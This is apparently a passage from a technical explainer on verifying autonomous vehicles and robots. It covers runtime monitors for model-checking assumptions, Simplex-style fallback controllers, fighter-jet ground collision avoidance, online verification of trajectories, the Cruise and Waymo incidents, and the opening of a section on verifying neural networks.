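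In the cruise control, the monitor took about 0.5 milliseconds per event. This time did not grow over traces of up to 500 events, because the expression never gets longer. The monitor also barely changed the program's memory use.

Nobody has yet proved that the generated environment model matches the trace expression, and Ferrando and colleagues leave that proof to future work. Their published translation rules appear to leave a small gap. The model checker never checks the case where the driver is accelerating and the car is at the speed limit in the first moment of a run, but the monitor accepts those two events in immediate succession. A run could therefore depart from the verified model without the monitor raising an alarm.

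### The driver who breaks the assumption

The altered cruise control described earlier passed the model checker under the assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, but crashed in simulation when the driver violated that assumption. With the monitor attached, the software logged an error when the driver accelerated unsafely. The error message included the event and the state in which the monitor rejected it, so a developer could see which assumption had failed. A team that saw this error during testing would know to change either the program or the assumption. On the road, the error could trigger a fallback controller.

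The monitor could report the problem before the crash because the assumption concerned the driver's action, which came first.

### A rover whose mast fails to open

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the method on a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover. The rover patrols four points, opening or closing its mast and arm along the way. Its agent receives eight true-or-false facts, which allow 256 combinations. Without constraints, the model checker ran out of memory.

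The team added nine constraints. The wheels, mast and arm must all be ready before the rover completes a movement. Neither the mast nor the arm can be open and closed at once, and every command to open or close them succeeds. With these constraints, the checker explored 10,438 states in 51 seconds. It proved that whenever the rover believes it is patrolling the first point with its mast open and its arm closed, it will eventually believe it is patrolling the second point with its mast closed and its arm open.

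The assumptions saved a few minutes in the cruise control, but they made the rover's proof possible. The rover's assumptions are also easier to break, because a motor can jam. When the team made the mast fail to open, the monitor reported a violation only after the rover issued its next command, to turn its wheels. The "cause" constraint sets no deadline, so the monitor would never raise an alarm if the rover kept waiting for its mast to open. A time limit would solve this, but it might cause false alarms when a working mast opens slowly. The monitor took about 0.68 milliseconds per event.

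### From a proof about motion to a check on two readings

A proof about continuous motion makes assumptions about quantities such as how far a vehicle travels between two sensor readings. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method turns the model used in such a proof into a monitor. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) builds on ModelPlex and includes an example with a small robot.

The robot drives along a corridor towards an obstacle at distance d. Its controller runs at least once every ε seconds and chooses a speed v, up to a maximum of V. The robot is slow compared with its braking power, so in the model it stops instantly. The robot may drive only if d ≥ εV and must otherwise stop. It covers at most εV before the controller runs again, so it can never reach a stationary obstacle. With a maximum speed of 25 cm/s and a cycle of 0.22 seconds, the robot must stop when the obstacle is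 less than 5.5 cm away.

Suppose the sensor reads d and then, t seconds later, d⁺. The monitor has to determine whether the model could have produced this change. ModelPlex starts from a formula which states that some run of the model leads from the first reading to the second. The vehicle's computer could not evaluate this formula quickly, because it contains a loop, free choices and a differential equation. A theorem prover therefore simplifies it in advance. It reduces the loop to a single cycle and replaces the equation of motion, d′ = −v, with its solution. Only arithmetic remains:

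(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v ≤ V) or v = 0

d⁺ = d − vt

0 ≤ t ≤ ε

The conditions cover the controller's decision, the motion and the timing. The prover justifies each simplification, so any pair of readings that passes the check fits the model. For example, if the robot is 50 cm from an obstacle and drives toward it at 20 cm/s for 0.2 seconds, the next reading should be 46 cm. A reading of 40 cm means something outside the model has happened, such as the obstacle moving closer.

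A reading of 45.9 cm would also fail, although real sensors are rarely that accurate. Mitsch and Platzer deal with this by adding limits on sensor error, actuator disturbance and clock drift to the model before they prove it safe, which gives a more tolerant monitor. Bohrer and colleagues instead replace the equation for d⁺ with a weaker condition that is still enough for the proof:

d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t)

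The remaining distance only has to cover how far the robot can travel in the rest of the control cycle, which is 0.4 cm in this example. A reading of 40 cm now passes. A reading of 1 cm also passes, but the controller then has to stop the robot. The weaker check raises fewer alarms about harmless differences, but it no longer detects that the obstacle has moved.

### Controller, prediction and model monitors

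ModelPlex produces three monitors that run at different points in the control cycle. Monitoring the safety condition itself would be simplest, but a monitor for "the robot has not hit the obstacle" reports a violation only after the collision.

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | After the controller chooses a command, before the actuators receive it | Whether the model allows this command |
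| Prediction monitor | At the same point | Whether the vehicle would stay safe until the next cycle even if its motion differed from the model by a fixed amount |
| Model monitor | At the start of the next cycle | Whether the model can explain the change since the last reading |

Suppose the robot is 6 cm from an obstacle that might approach at up to 10 cm/s. The controller monitor accepts a speed of 25 cm/s, because 6 cm is more than the required 5.5 cm. The prediction monitor rejects that speed, because the gap could shrink by 7.7 cm before the next cycle. The model monitor could detect the obstacle's movement only at the next reading, by which time the robot and obstacle might have collided.

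A prediction monitor needs a limit on how far the vehicle's real motion can differ from the model. Sensors take readings only at intervals, and without this limit the vehicle could do anything between readings. Mitsch and Platzer state that safety then cannot be guaranteed. The other monitors still detect a difference at the next reading, but the response may come too late.

One simulation demonstrates the controller and model monitors on a water tank that must not overflow. The controller adjusts the flow every two seconds. At 4 seconds it commanded too much inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the command with one to drain the tank. From 12 to 14 seconds, extra water flowed in although the controller's commands were acceptable. The controller monitor could not detect this, but the model monitor did at 14 seconds. The extra inflow was small enough for the tank to drain in time.

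Controller monitors can be small. One for a cruise control contains 78 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, and one for a ground robot contains 108. Model monitors can be much larger. An older version of the software produced one with 19,850 operators for a car that adapts to speed limits.

### From the monitor to machine code

A correct formula can still fail on a real computer, for example because of rounding. Bohrer and colleagues therefore proved that each step from the model to the machine code preserves safety. Their program represents every quantity by a lower and an upper limit. If these limits are too far apart to settle a comparison, the program treats the check as failed.

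The program ran on a small wheeled robot with two controllers, one correct and one that sped up near an obstacle. When the faulty controller's command would have been unsafe, the monitor rejected it and the program stopped the robot. In tests with moving obstacles, the robot followed an obstacle that moved away, and it stopped before reaching one that approached.

The guarantee is weaker when the environment doesn't behave as the model assumes. If the controller chooses a bad command, the program can substitute one that the proof covers. But if an obstacle moves in a way the model rules out, there may be no safe command, and stopping is only a best effort. In simulation, the monitor detected malicious obstacles and large disturbances. The paper's text describes the fallback as having then ensured safety, but the graph's caption refers to collisions caused by the environment.

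### Autoware in two simulators

Autoware is open-source driving software used in research and in some real vehicles. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) studied the component that makes the car follow a planned path. The path consists of waypoints, each with a target speed. The component steers along an arc towards a point ahead and accelerates or brakes to match the target speed.

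Ishii proved two theorems about a simplified model of this component. The first is that the vehicle stays within a narrow band around the arc to its waypoint, and its speed is close enough to the target whenever it reaches the waypoint. The second is that some sequence of commands will take the vehicle to the waypoint as long as the waypoint lies ahead and the vehicle is moving. Both theorems require the vehicle's position, speed, steering and acceleration to meet certain conditions, and the monitor was built to check those conditions.

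Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in both a simple simulator and AWSIM, which models the vehicle's physics in more detail. A script divided the recordings into overlapping windows, each covering the approach to one waypoint. The vehicle counted as reaching the waypoint if it came within 0.2 metres of it at a speed within 0.8 m/s of the target speed.

| Result for the window | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
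|---|---|---|
| Met every condition and reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met every condition but missed the waypoint | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Broke a condition but reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not meet the conditions at the start | 9.4% | 11.2% |

In both simulators, and at every tolerance Ishii tried, the vehicle reached its waypoint whenever a window met every condition. The theorems show only that some sequence of commands would reach the waypoint, not that Autoware will choose it, so the experiment adds evidence about the real controller that the proof could not supply.

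The monitor also measured how closely the software fits the model. Reducing the tolerance from 20 centimetres to 5 lowered the share of windows that met every condition and reached the waypoint to 63.9% in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM. Although the settings limited the controller's commands to 1 m/s², the recordings contained accelerations of up to 2.5 m/s². Ishii set the model's limit at 1.5 m/s² to allow for most of these.

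All the driving was simulated, and the script checked it only afterwards, although Ishii considers the check fast enough to run during a drive. Seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM left no recordings because planning or control had failed, so the percentages exclude them. Failures were more common on bends with a radius under about 5 metres, so excluding them probably makes the controller look better than it is. The theorems also cover only path following, so a car could pass every check and still hit another vehicle on its path.

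### A drone inside a tube

*Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics* (Desai, Dreossi and Seshia, 2017) uses a monitor to connect two layers of a surveillance drone's software. The upper layer, about 3,500 lines of code, plans routes around fixed obstacles and responds to events such as a low battery. The paper treats the lower layer, which flies the drone, as a black box.

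To check the upper layer, the model checker assumes that a drone ordered to fly to a point stays inside a tube around the straight line to that point and arrives within a time limit. The planner chooses only obstacle-free tubes, so a drone that stays inside them cannot hit an obstacle. During the flight, a monitor checks that the drone stays inside its tube.

A drone will often stray out of a narrow tube, but a wide one makes the planner reject routes that the drone could safely fly. Desai and colleagues fitted the width and the time limit to more than 1,000 recorded trajectories. For a level flight of 10 metres, their formula gives a radius of about 1.7 metres. They then flew 50 trajectories around a tilted figure of eight, and two broke the assumption. They call the limits "tight but not sound", so they still need the monitor.

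The two checks found different faults. Within minutes, the model checker found that the software allowed the drone to take off with a low battery. Simulated flights had missed this because the simulator always started with a full battery. The model checker could not have found the drone straying out of its tube, because staying inside the tube was one of its assumptions. The monitor detected the drone leaving its tube twice on one simulated flight. On another, a separate monitor found the drone less than half a metre from an obstacle.

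The monitor also measures how much room the drone has left inside the tube, using the same kind of score that guides a search for failing tests. A falling score can warn the system before the drone leaves the tube. The team ran the real flight-control software, but only on a simulated drone. Their model checker explores only selected states of a large program, so its result is weaker than a full proof.

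### Assumptions that a monitor cannot check

A monitor cannot check whether the sensors are accurate if it has no other source of information. If the cruise control's radar loses the car in front and "safe" stays true, the monitor reports no violation when the driver accelerates. The robot's guarantee also assumes that its sensor readings are correct, although its distance sensor detects obstacles only about 94% of the time.

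A monitor can sometimes detect a sensor fault indirectly. If the robot's reading jumps from 50 cm to 200 cm because the sensor has lost the obstacle, the equation d⁺ = d − vt fails and the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor that checks only the weaker condition d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t), to avoid false alarms, would miss the fault because that condition still holds. If the sensor never detected the obstacle at all, neither check would detect the fault.

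Some assumptions concern things the vehicle does not measure, such as ice for the cruise control. Engineers could add a grip sensor, or have the vehicle compare the braking it commanded with the deceleration it achieved, but they would first have to realise that the proof depends on grip.

Other assumptions, such as the assumption that each satellite eventually reports its position, never fail at a specific moment. Engineers can monitor this one by adding a deadline, but they then have to check that the proof still holds with the deadline.

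Checking an assumption about a probability takes many observations. If a proof assumes that a robot has a 2% chance of halting at each point it visits, one halt does not contradict it. Over 1,000 visits, about 20 halts would fit the assumption and 50 would be strong evidence against it. A fleet operator can collect this evidence from logs, but a monitor on one vehicle cannot gather enough of it in time to help on the current journey.

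### How much danger a warning indicates

Breaking an assumption does not always cause a crash, as in the earlier example of a driver who presses both pedals. Ferrando and colleagues leave open how to distinguish dangerous violations from acceptable ones.

One of the proof's assumptions would probably cause false alarms. The "before" constraint requires the driver to accelerate before the car first reaches the speed limit, but cruise control can bring the car to the limit by itself. The monitor would then report a violation on an ordinary drive. Engineers could discover this in a few test drives and remove the constraint, though model checking would then take longer.

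In the Autoware results, how well a warning predicted a miss depended heavily on the chosen tolerances. With a speed tolerance of 0.8 m/s, 84% of the windows that started within the conditions and later broke one missed the waypoint in the simple simulator, and 90% did in AWSIM, so a warning usually came before a miss. When Ishii widened the tolerance to 3.2 m/s, the figures fell to 25% and 43%, so most warnings in the simple simulator came before a success. A miss means only that the car passed more than 20 centimetres from its waypoint or at the wrong speed, which is often harmless.

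A failed assumption invalidates only the proofs that rely on it. Anything engineers proved in an unstructured model still holds, because that proof never used the assumption. If engineers recorded which proofs depend on which assumptions, a warning could list the guarantees the vehicle has lost.

Whether a guarantee can return after an assumption is violated depends on the kind of proof. A model checker covers the states the system can reach from its starting states while the assumptions hold. After a violation, the agent may be in a state the checker never visited, even if the driver goes back to behaving as expected. A proof with an invariant works from any state that satisfies the invariant, so it applies again once the robot's distance and speed satisfy the invariant after a disturbance.

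Silence from the monitor does not guarantee safety either, because the proved property may be too weak, as it was in the cruise control.

Even a correct warning may come too late. In the earlier example from code analysis, a car travels at 30 m/s, 36 metres behind a car at 20 m/s, and the proof assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 2 m/s². If the car in front instead brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres, which gives the car behind 61 metres in which to stop. At the controller's maximum braking of 4 m/s², the car behind needs 112.5 metres, so it would crash even if the monitor and the controller both reacted instantly. An emergency system that could brake at 8 m/s² would need about 56 metres. That leaves less than 5 metres, which the car covers in about 0.16 seconds, for the monitor to raise the alarm and the brakes to take effect.

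## Acting on a warning: fallback controllers and plans verified on the road

A monitor that only reports danger depends on someone else to avoid it. Engineers put six systems on the F-16 fighter to warn pilots that they were about to fly into the ground, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Warnings could not help a pilot who had lost consciousness, and pilots ignored or switched off systems that annoyed them by warning too early.

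A driverless car has no pilot to warn, and a remote operator would rarely have time to understand the situation and brake. The warning therefore has to trigger an action directly. Runtime assurance pairs a monitor with a simpler fallback controller that takes over when the monitor detects danger.

### A capable controller and a simple one

The best-known design for this is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed. It has three parts: a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The capable controller drives as long as the simple one could still take over and keep the vehicle safe.

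In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha introduces the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one safely if a small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The combined system therefore always sorts correctly, even if the fast program has many bugs.

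This works because checking whether a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. Driving has no such simple check, since it is often impossible to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would lead to instead. The switch accepts the command if the simple controller could still keep the vehicle stable from that state.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which engineers understood well after more than 25 years of use. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

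The capable controller needs no proof in this design, but the rest of the system does. Sha lists three requirements:

- Faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switch.
- The simple controller always runs on time.
- The simple controller works correctly despite every fault that the engineers have assumed could occur.

A car could violate the first requirement if both controllers shared a computer and the complex software used up its memory. Shared perception software is a subtler problem, because if it misses a pedestrian, neither controller would brake. Ariane 5's backup unit was useless for a similar reason, since it was identical to the main unit.

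### Recoverable states

The switch needs to know from which states the fallback controller can keep the vehicle safe. Let x be the current state, u a command, and w whatever the surroundings do during the next step. The next state is then f(x, u, w). Let b(x) be the command that the fallback controller would give in state x. A set K of collision-free states is recoverable if the fallback controller never leaves it:

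x ∈ K ⇒ f(x, b(x), w) ∈ K for every w that the environment model allows

The switch accepts a command u from the capable controller only if f(x, u, w) is also in K for every such w. Otherwise it sends b(x). A vehicle that starts in K therefore stays in K forever, because the switch's check guarantees that the next state is in K if u is accepted, and the definition of K guarantees the same for b(x).

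A state can lie outside K before any collision happens, as with the safe set that Nenchev and colleagues calculated for cruise control. For example, a car is already outside K if it is 40 metres from a wall and needs 52 metres to stop.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly looser definition, requiring only that some command keeps the vehicle in the set. Such a set shows that an escape exists, but the fallback controller might not find it. For example, a car might be able to avoid a crash by swerving, while its fallback controller can only brake.

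Engineers can calculate K before deployment and store it, or test each state as it comes up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on these designs, calls the first approach explicit monitoring and the second implicit. An implicit monitor simulates the fallback controller from the state the vehicle is about to enter and checks whether the simulated path stays safe. This avoids storing a huge set, but the simulation covers only a limited time, so the simulated path has to end in a state that is safe indefinitely. For a car, engineers usually choose a standstill at the side of the road.

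The tutorial also describes a gentler alternative to switching, a filter that changes the capable controller's command only as much as safety requires. If the planner commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² and anything above 0.5 m/s² would take the car out of K, the filter sends 0.5. Passengers might not notice the change, whereas a switch to full braking could surprise the driver behind.

### How much delay a car can afford

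Consider a car travelling at 25 m/s (about 56 mph) that can brake at 6 m/s². Once the brakes are fully on, it needs

v²/2b = 25²/(2 × 6) ≈ 52.1 metres

where b now stands for the deceleration. Before that, the sensors have to take a reading, the perception software has to process it, the monitor has to reach a verdict, and the brakes have to build up pressure. The car travels another 25 metres for every second this takes. The table shows what happens if the car first detects a stationary obstacle 80 metres ahead.

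| Total delay | Deceleration | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 64.6 m | Stops 15.4 m before the obstacle |
| 1.5 s | 6 m/s² | 89.6 m | Hits it at about 10.7 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² (wet road) | 90.6 m | Hits it at about 9.2 m/s |

In the second row, the car covers 37.5 metres before it starts to brake, which leaves 42.5 metres. It hits the obstacle at √(25² − 2 × 6 × 42.5) ≈ 10.7 m/s, or 24 mph. The longest delay that still avoids a collision on a dry road is (80 − 52.1)/25, or about 1.1 seconds.

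Measures against false alarms use up some of that time. Uber's test car in Tempe suppressed braking for one second after it recognised an emergency. At 25 m/s, that delay would use almost all of the 1.1 seconds available. A car travels another 5 metres while it waits for three matching readings, as in the earlier lane-detector example.

The switch also has to allow for what the capable controller might do before the next check. If the switch checks every 0.1 seconds and the controller could accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks, the car might be travelling at 25.2 m/s when the fallback begins. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car needs about 68 metres to stop instead of 64.6.

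In the last row, a switch set for dry-road braking wrongly classifies the car as recoverable at 80 metres, and a faster monitor can't fix that. If engineers always assumed a wet road, the fallback would brake 26 metres too early on dry days.

### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

The US Air Force has used a form of runtime assurance since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. The pilot is the capable controller that nobody can verify. The monitor and the fallback are conventional software and, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), contain no machine learning.

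Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out how the system decides when to act:

- It scans a stored terrain map ahead of the aircraft and keeps only the highest point at each distance. This turns a three-dimensional landscape into a single line of peaks.
- It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began its recovery now. The prediction includes a short delay, a roll until the wings are level, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and a climb.
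- It compares the two, allowing for uncertainty in both. If waiting any longer would bring the recovery path into the terrain, it starts the recovery.

This is an implicit monitor, since the software keeps simulating the fallback to see if it would still work.

The system measures danger by the time left before impact, while previous ones used altitude. An aircraft flying at 250 m/s loses about 217 metres of height per second in a 60-degree dive and 43 metres per second in a 10-degree dive. A warning at 500 metres would therefore come 2.3 seconds before impact in the steep dive, which is probably too late, and 11.5 seconds before in the shallow one, which is probably irritatingly early.

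Early activations matter because pilots can switch the system off. Its designers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team quantified the second aim. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, so that the team could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The time between the comfort limit and the last moment at which a recovery would just clear the ground became the "nuisance budget".

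Pilots generally did not want to come within about 1.5 seconds of the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The team set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. A pilot who is awake and aware of the danger should already have pulled up by then, so the system is unlikely to interrupt a deliberate manoeuvre. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

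This leaves a very small margin for error, so the predictions have to be accurate. An experimental F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries by 2009. For the final version, test crews began with at least four seconds of reaction time to spare and worked down in stages to 1.5. The system was designed to prevent up to 98% of the types of accident that had happened in the past.

Counts of the aircraft saved differ slightly. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that in the latest official figure, from 2022, the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The 12 F-16s carried 13 pilots, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. Lockheed Martin accepts only one of the three F-22 cases, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and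 its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In one of the disputed cases, over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, the software sounded an alert and the disoriented pilot recovered the aircraft himself. The Air Force counted this as a save because he had not noticed the danger before the alert.

That case shows that a warning can be enough when the person who hears it is able to respond. In other cases, a warning clearly wasn't enough. For example, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system had begun to recover the aircraft before he woke up. Calling any incident a save means judging what would have happened otherwise, but that is easy when the pilot is unconscious and the aircraft is diving towards the ground.

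The US Navy's F/A-18 Super Hornets have had a system that only warns the pilot. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the Navy will fit them with Auto GCAS.

Planning a recovery is harder for a car than for an aircraft avoiding the ground, which does not move and which the aircraft has on a map. A car's obstacles include people who may change direction at any moment, so a recovery path that is clear now could be blocked a second later.

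### A proved escape plan before every manoeuvre

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich developed a method called online verification to deal with moving obstacles. Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff describe a version for city traffic in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (2020). It works as a safety layer around any existing planner and repeats the following steps while the car drives:

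- The software calculates every place that each nearby road user could occupy over the next few seconds without breaking traffic rules.
- The planner proposes a trajectory. The software checks that the first part of it stays clear of all those places.
- The software then looks for an escape plan that starts where this first part ends, also stays clear of those places, and leads to a state that is safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable spot.
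- If both steps succeed in time, the car drives the first part of the new trajectory and keeps the new escape plan in reserve. If either fails, the car follows the escape plan from the previous round.

The safety argument has the same structure as the one for Simplex. The car starts with a verified escape plan and replaces it only with a verified trajectory that ends in another escape plan. The car therefore still has a safe option if the planner fails completely or the software runs out of time.

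The first step considers sets of positions because a guarantee has to cover more than the most likely path. Suppose a car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and could brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After one second, it will be between 6 and 11 metres further on. After two seconds, it will be between 6.25 metres further on, where full braking would have stopped it, and 24 metres. The range soon becomes so wide that an autonomous car planning far ahead would have nowhere to go. Online verification therefore checks only a short stretch at a time and starts again from new measurements.

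Verifying plans on the road is like repeating a small design-time proof throughout the drive. Unlike a proof before release, which has to cover every situation the car could meet, the online check covers only the next few seconds from the current situation, so the calculation can feasibly include continuous motion and several road users.

Pek and colleagues tested the method on critical situations recorded in city traffic, including a left turn at a junction and a pedestrian crossing where pedestrians had no right of way. The car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that didn't account for other road users. Such a planner often produces trajectories that would hit someone, which makes this a demanding test of the safety layer. However, road users in a recording can't react to the simulated car, so the test doesn't show how real drivers would respond to its braking.

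The paper calls its guarantee "legal safety": the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the rules. A driver who runs a red light can still hit the car. Once the software detects a road user breaking a rule, it can stop assuming that this person will follow it, but by then a collision may be unavoidable. The guarantee also assumes that the car detects everyone nearby and that its brakes and steering perform as modelled. The monitors described earlier, such as those from ModelPlex, could check the assumption about brakes and steering.

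People the car can't see need separate treatment. Suppose a parked van could hide a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the car can stop before reaching the van only if

0.5v + v²/12 ≤ 20

which gives a maximum speed of about 12.8 m/s, or 29 mph. A car that keeps an escape plan for this case slows down before anyone appears. Zheng and colleagues call this proactive safety, as opposed to reactive safety, in which the car responds only once it has detected the hazard. Their survey finds that designers mostly handle faults inside the vehicle reactively, and increasingly use proactive methods for the behaviour of other road users. For unusual situations that the designers did not foresee, most systems still rely on test results without a formal guarantee.

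### Choosing the manoeuvre most likely to succeed

A car can also use a model checker while it drives to compare its options. In *Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues (2021) use two model checkers. Before deployment, MCMAS, a model checker for systems of several agents, checks whether the agent's rules, beliefs and actions are consistent. During the drive, the agent generates several possible movements, PRISM calculates the probability that each will succeed, and the agent chooses the one most likely to succeed.

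The team built this for a small electric vehicle, a Tata Ace, that finds a space in a car park and parks itself. They tested it in simulation and implemented it on the real vehicle. Markers on the parking spaces helped the cameras recognise them, so the setting was much simpler than a city street.

The difference from online verification is clearest when every option is risky. If the three available movements have success probabilities of 90%, 94% and 97%, the agent picks the third, although it fails 3% of the time. Online verification would reject all three if each could end in a collision because of some legal behaviour by another road user, and would follow its escape plan instead. Small probabilities of failure also add up, so a car that makes 50 manoeuvres a day, each with a 99.9% chance of success, will have one fail about every 20 days. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether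 failure means a second attempt at parking or a collision.

Probabilistic methods have an advantage in dense traffic. A car required to be safe against every legal behaviour may wait a long time to merge, because any approaching driver could legally speed up. A probabilistic method can take into account that most won't. It can also include illegal behaviour, such as a pedestrian crossing on red, as an unlikely event. But it needs the probabilities of rare, dangerous events, which are hard to measure.

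For car safety, I expect the two methods to work best together, with verification ruling out options that leave the car no escape and probabilities ranking the rest.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

A fallback can be dangerous if it starts from a state its designers did not anticipate. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured.

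Cruise commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent and published it in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and had lost track of the woman, although her legs were visible to one of the cameras. The car was designed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

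Pulling over is often a reasonable fallback after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. It is safe only if nobody is under or right next to the car. In the notation above, the car was outside K when the fallback began, but its perception software placed it inside. Even a correct proof that the car always reaches the roadside without hitting another vehicle would not have helped the woman.

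The designers of Auto GCAS allow the system to act only when they can be reasonably certain that it won't make things worse. Under that rule, the Cruise car would have stayed still until someone confirmed that it was safe to move. Cruise made a similar change in November 2023, when it recalled 950 vehicles. It told the US road safety regulator that its cars might pull over after a crash when they should remain stationary, and it updated the software to prevent this.

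Cruise estimated in the recall notice that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The hundred-car fleet in Kalra and Paddock's calculation would take about six months to four and a half years to cover that distance, so road testing was unlikely to reveal the fault before release. Engineers could have found the fault much more cheaply by staging the situation with a dummy, but only if they had thought to test for a person trapped under the car.

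### Robotaxis waiting at dark traffic lights

Stopping and asking for help can also go wrong, especially when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and stayed there, adding to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening.

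Waymo explained the cause three days later in *Autonomously Navigating the Real World*. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation of their assessment of the situation from a remote employee. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut. However, the power cut led to so many requests in a short time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

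Suppose the remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute, so a fleet sending 60 causes no lasting backlog. If the fleet sends 90 instead, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front of the queue.

Every car in that queue is behaving as designed, so a monitor that checks each one for collisions would report nothing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that runtime assurance has concentrated on this kind of safety, and proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its journey. That would help a single car avoid getting stuck. It would not be enough in a power cut, because the whole fleet shared a limited number of people, and whether one car's request caused harm depended on how many others were asking at the same time.

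Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It also planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. These changes reduce the number of requests, but they remove some human checks on whether a car has interpreted a junction correctly. To find out how many checks it can safely remove, Waymo would have to simulate a power cut for the whole fleet and the people who answer its requests.

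## Learned components and language-model agents

Most of the proofs described so far concern rules that a person wrote. If Dennis's agent gives path-following the wrong priority, an engineer can find the faulty line and correct it. A neural network instead consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights, which may number in the thousands or billions, until the outputs fit a set of examples. An engineer cannot tell from any one weight how the network recognises a cyclist.

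Proving that a network recognises pedestrians correctly requires an exact definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which nobody has. If engineers could write one, they would not need to train a network to find pedestrians. Testing doesn't require such a definition, because people can label the images, but it covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Even a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels consists of 8,112 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10¹⁹⁵³⁶ such images. Most are noise that no camera would ever record, but nobody can specify exactly which ones. Runtime monitoring is limited because the monitor often gets its information about the road from the same network it is supposed to check.

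### A collision-avoidance system with five inputs

Proofs about neural networks work best when there are few inputs and each has a physical meaning. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. They then trained 45 small networks that could replace the table using less than 3 megabytes.

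Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns. The system then gives the advice with the lowest score.

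A property of such a network N has the form

∀x ∈ X: N(x) ∈ Y

where X is a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. For example, X could contain every situation with another aircraft directly ahead, and Y every output in which "clear of conflict" does not win. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice at some point between the tested ones.

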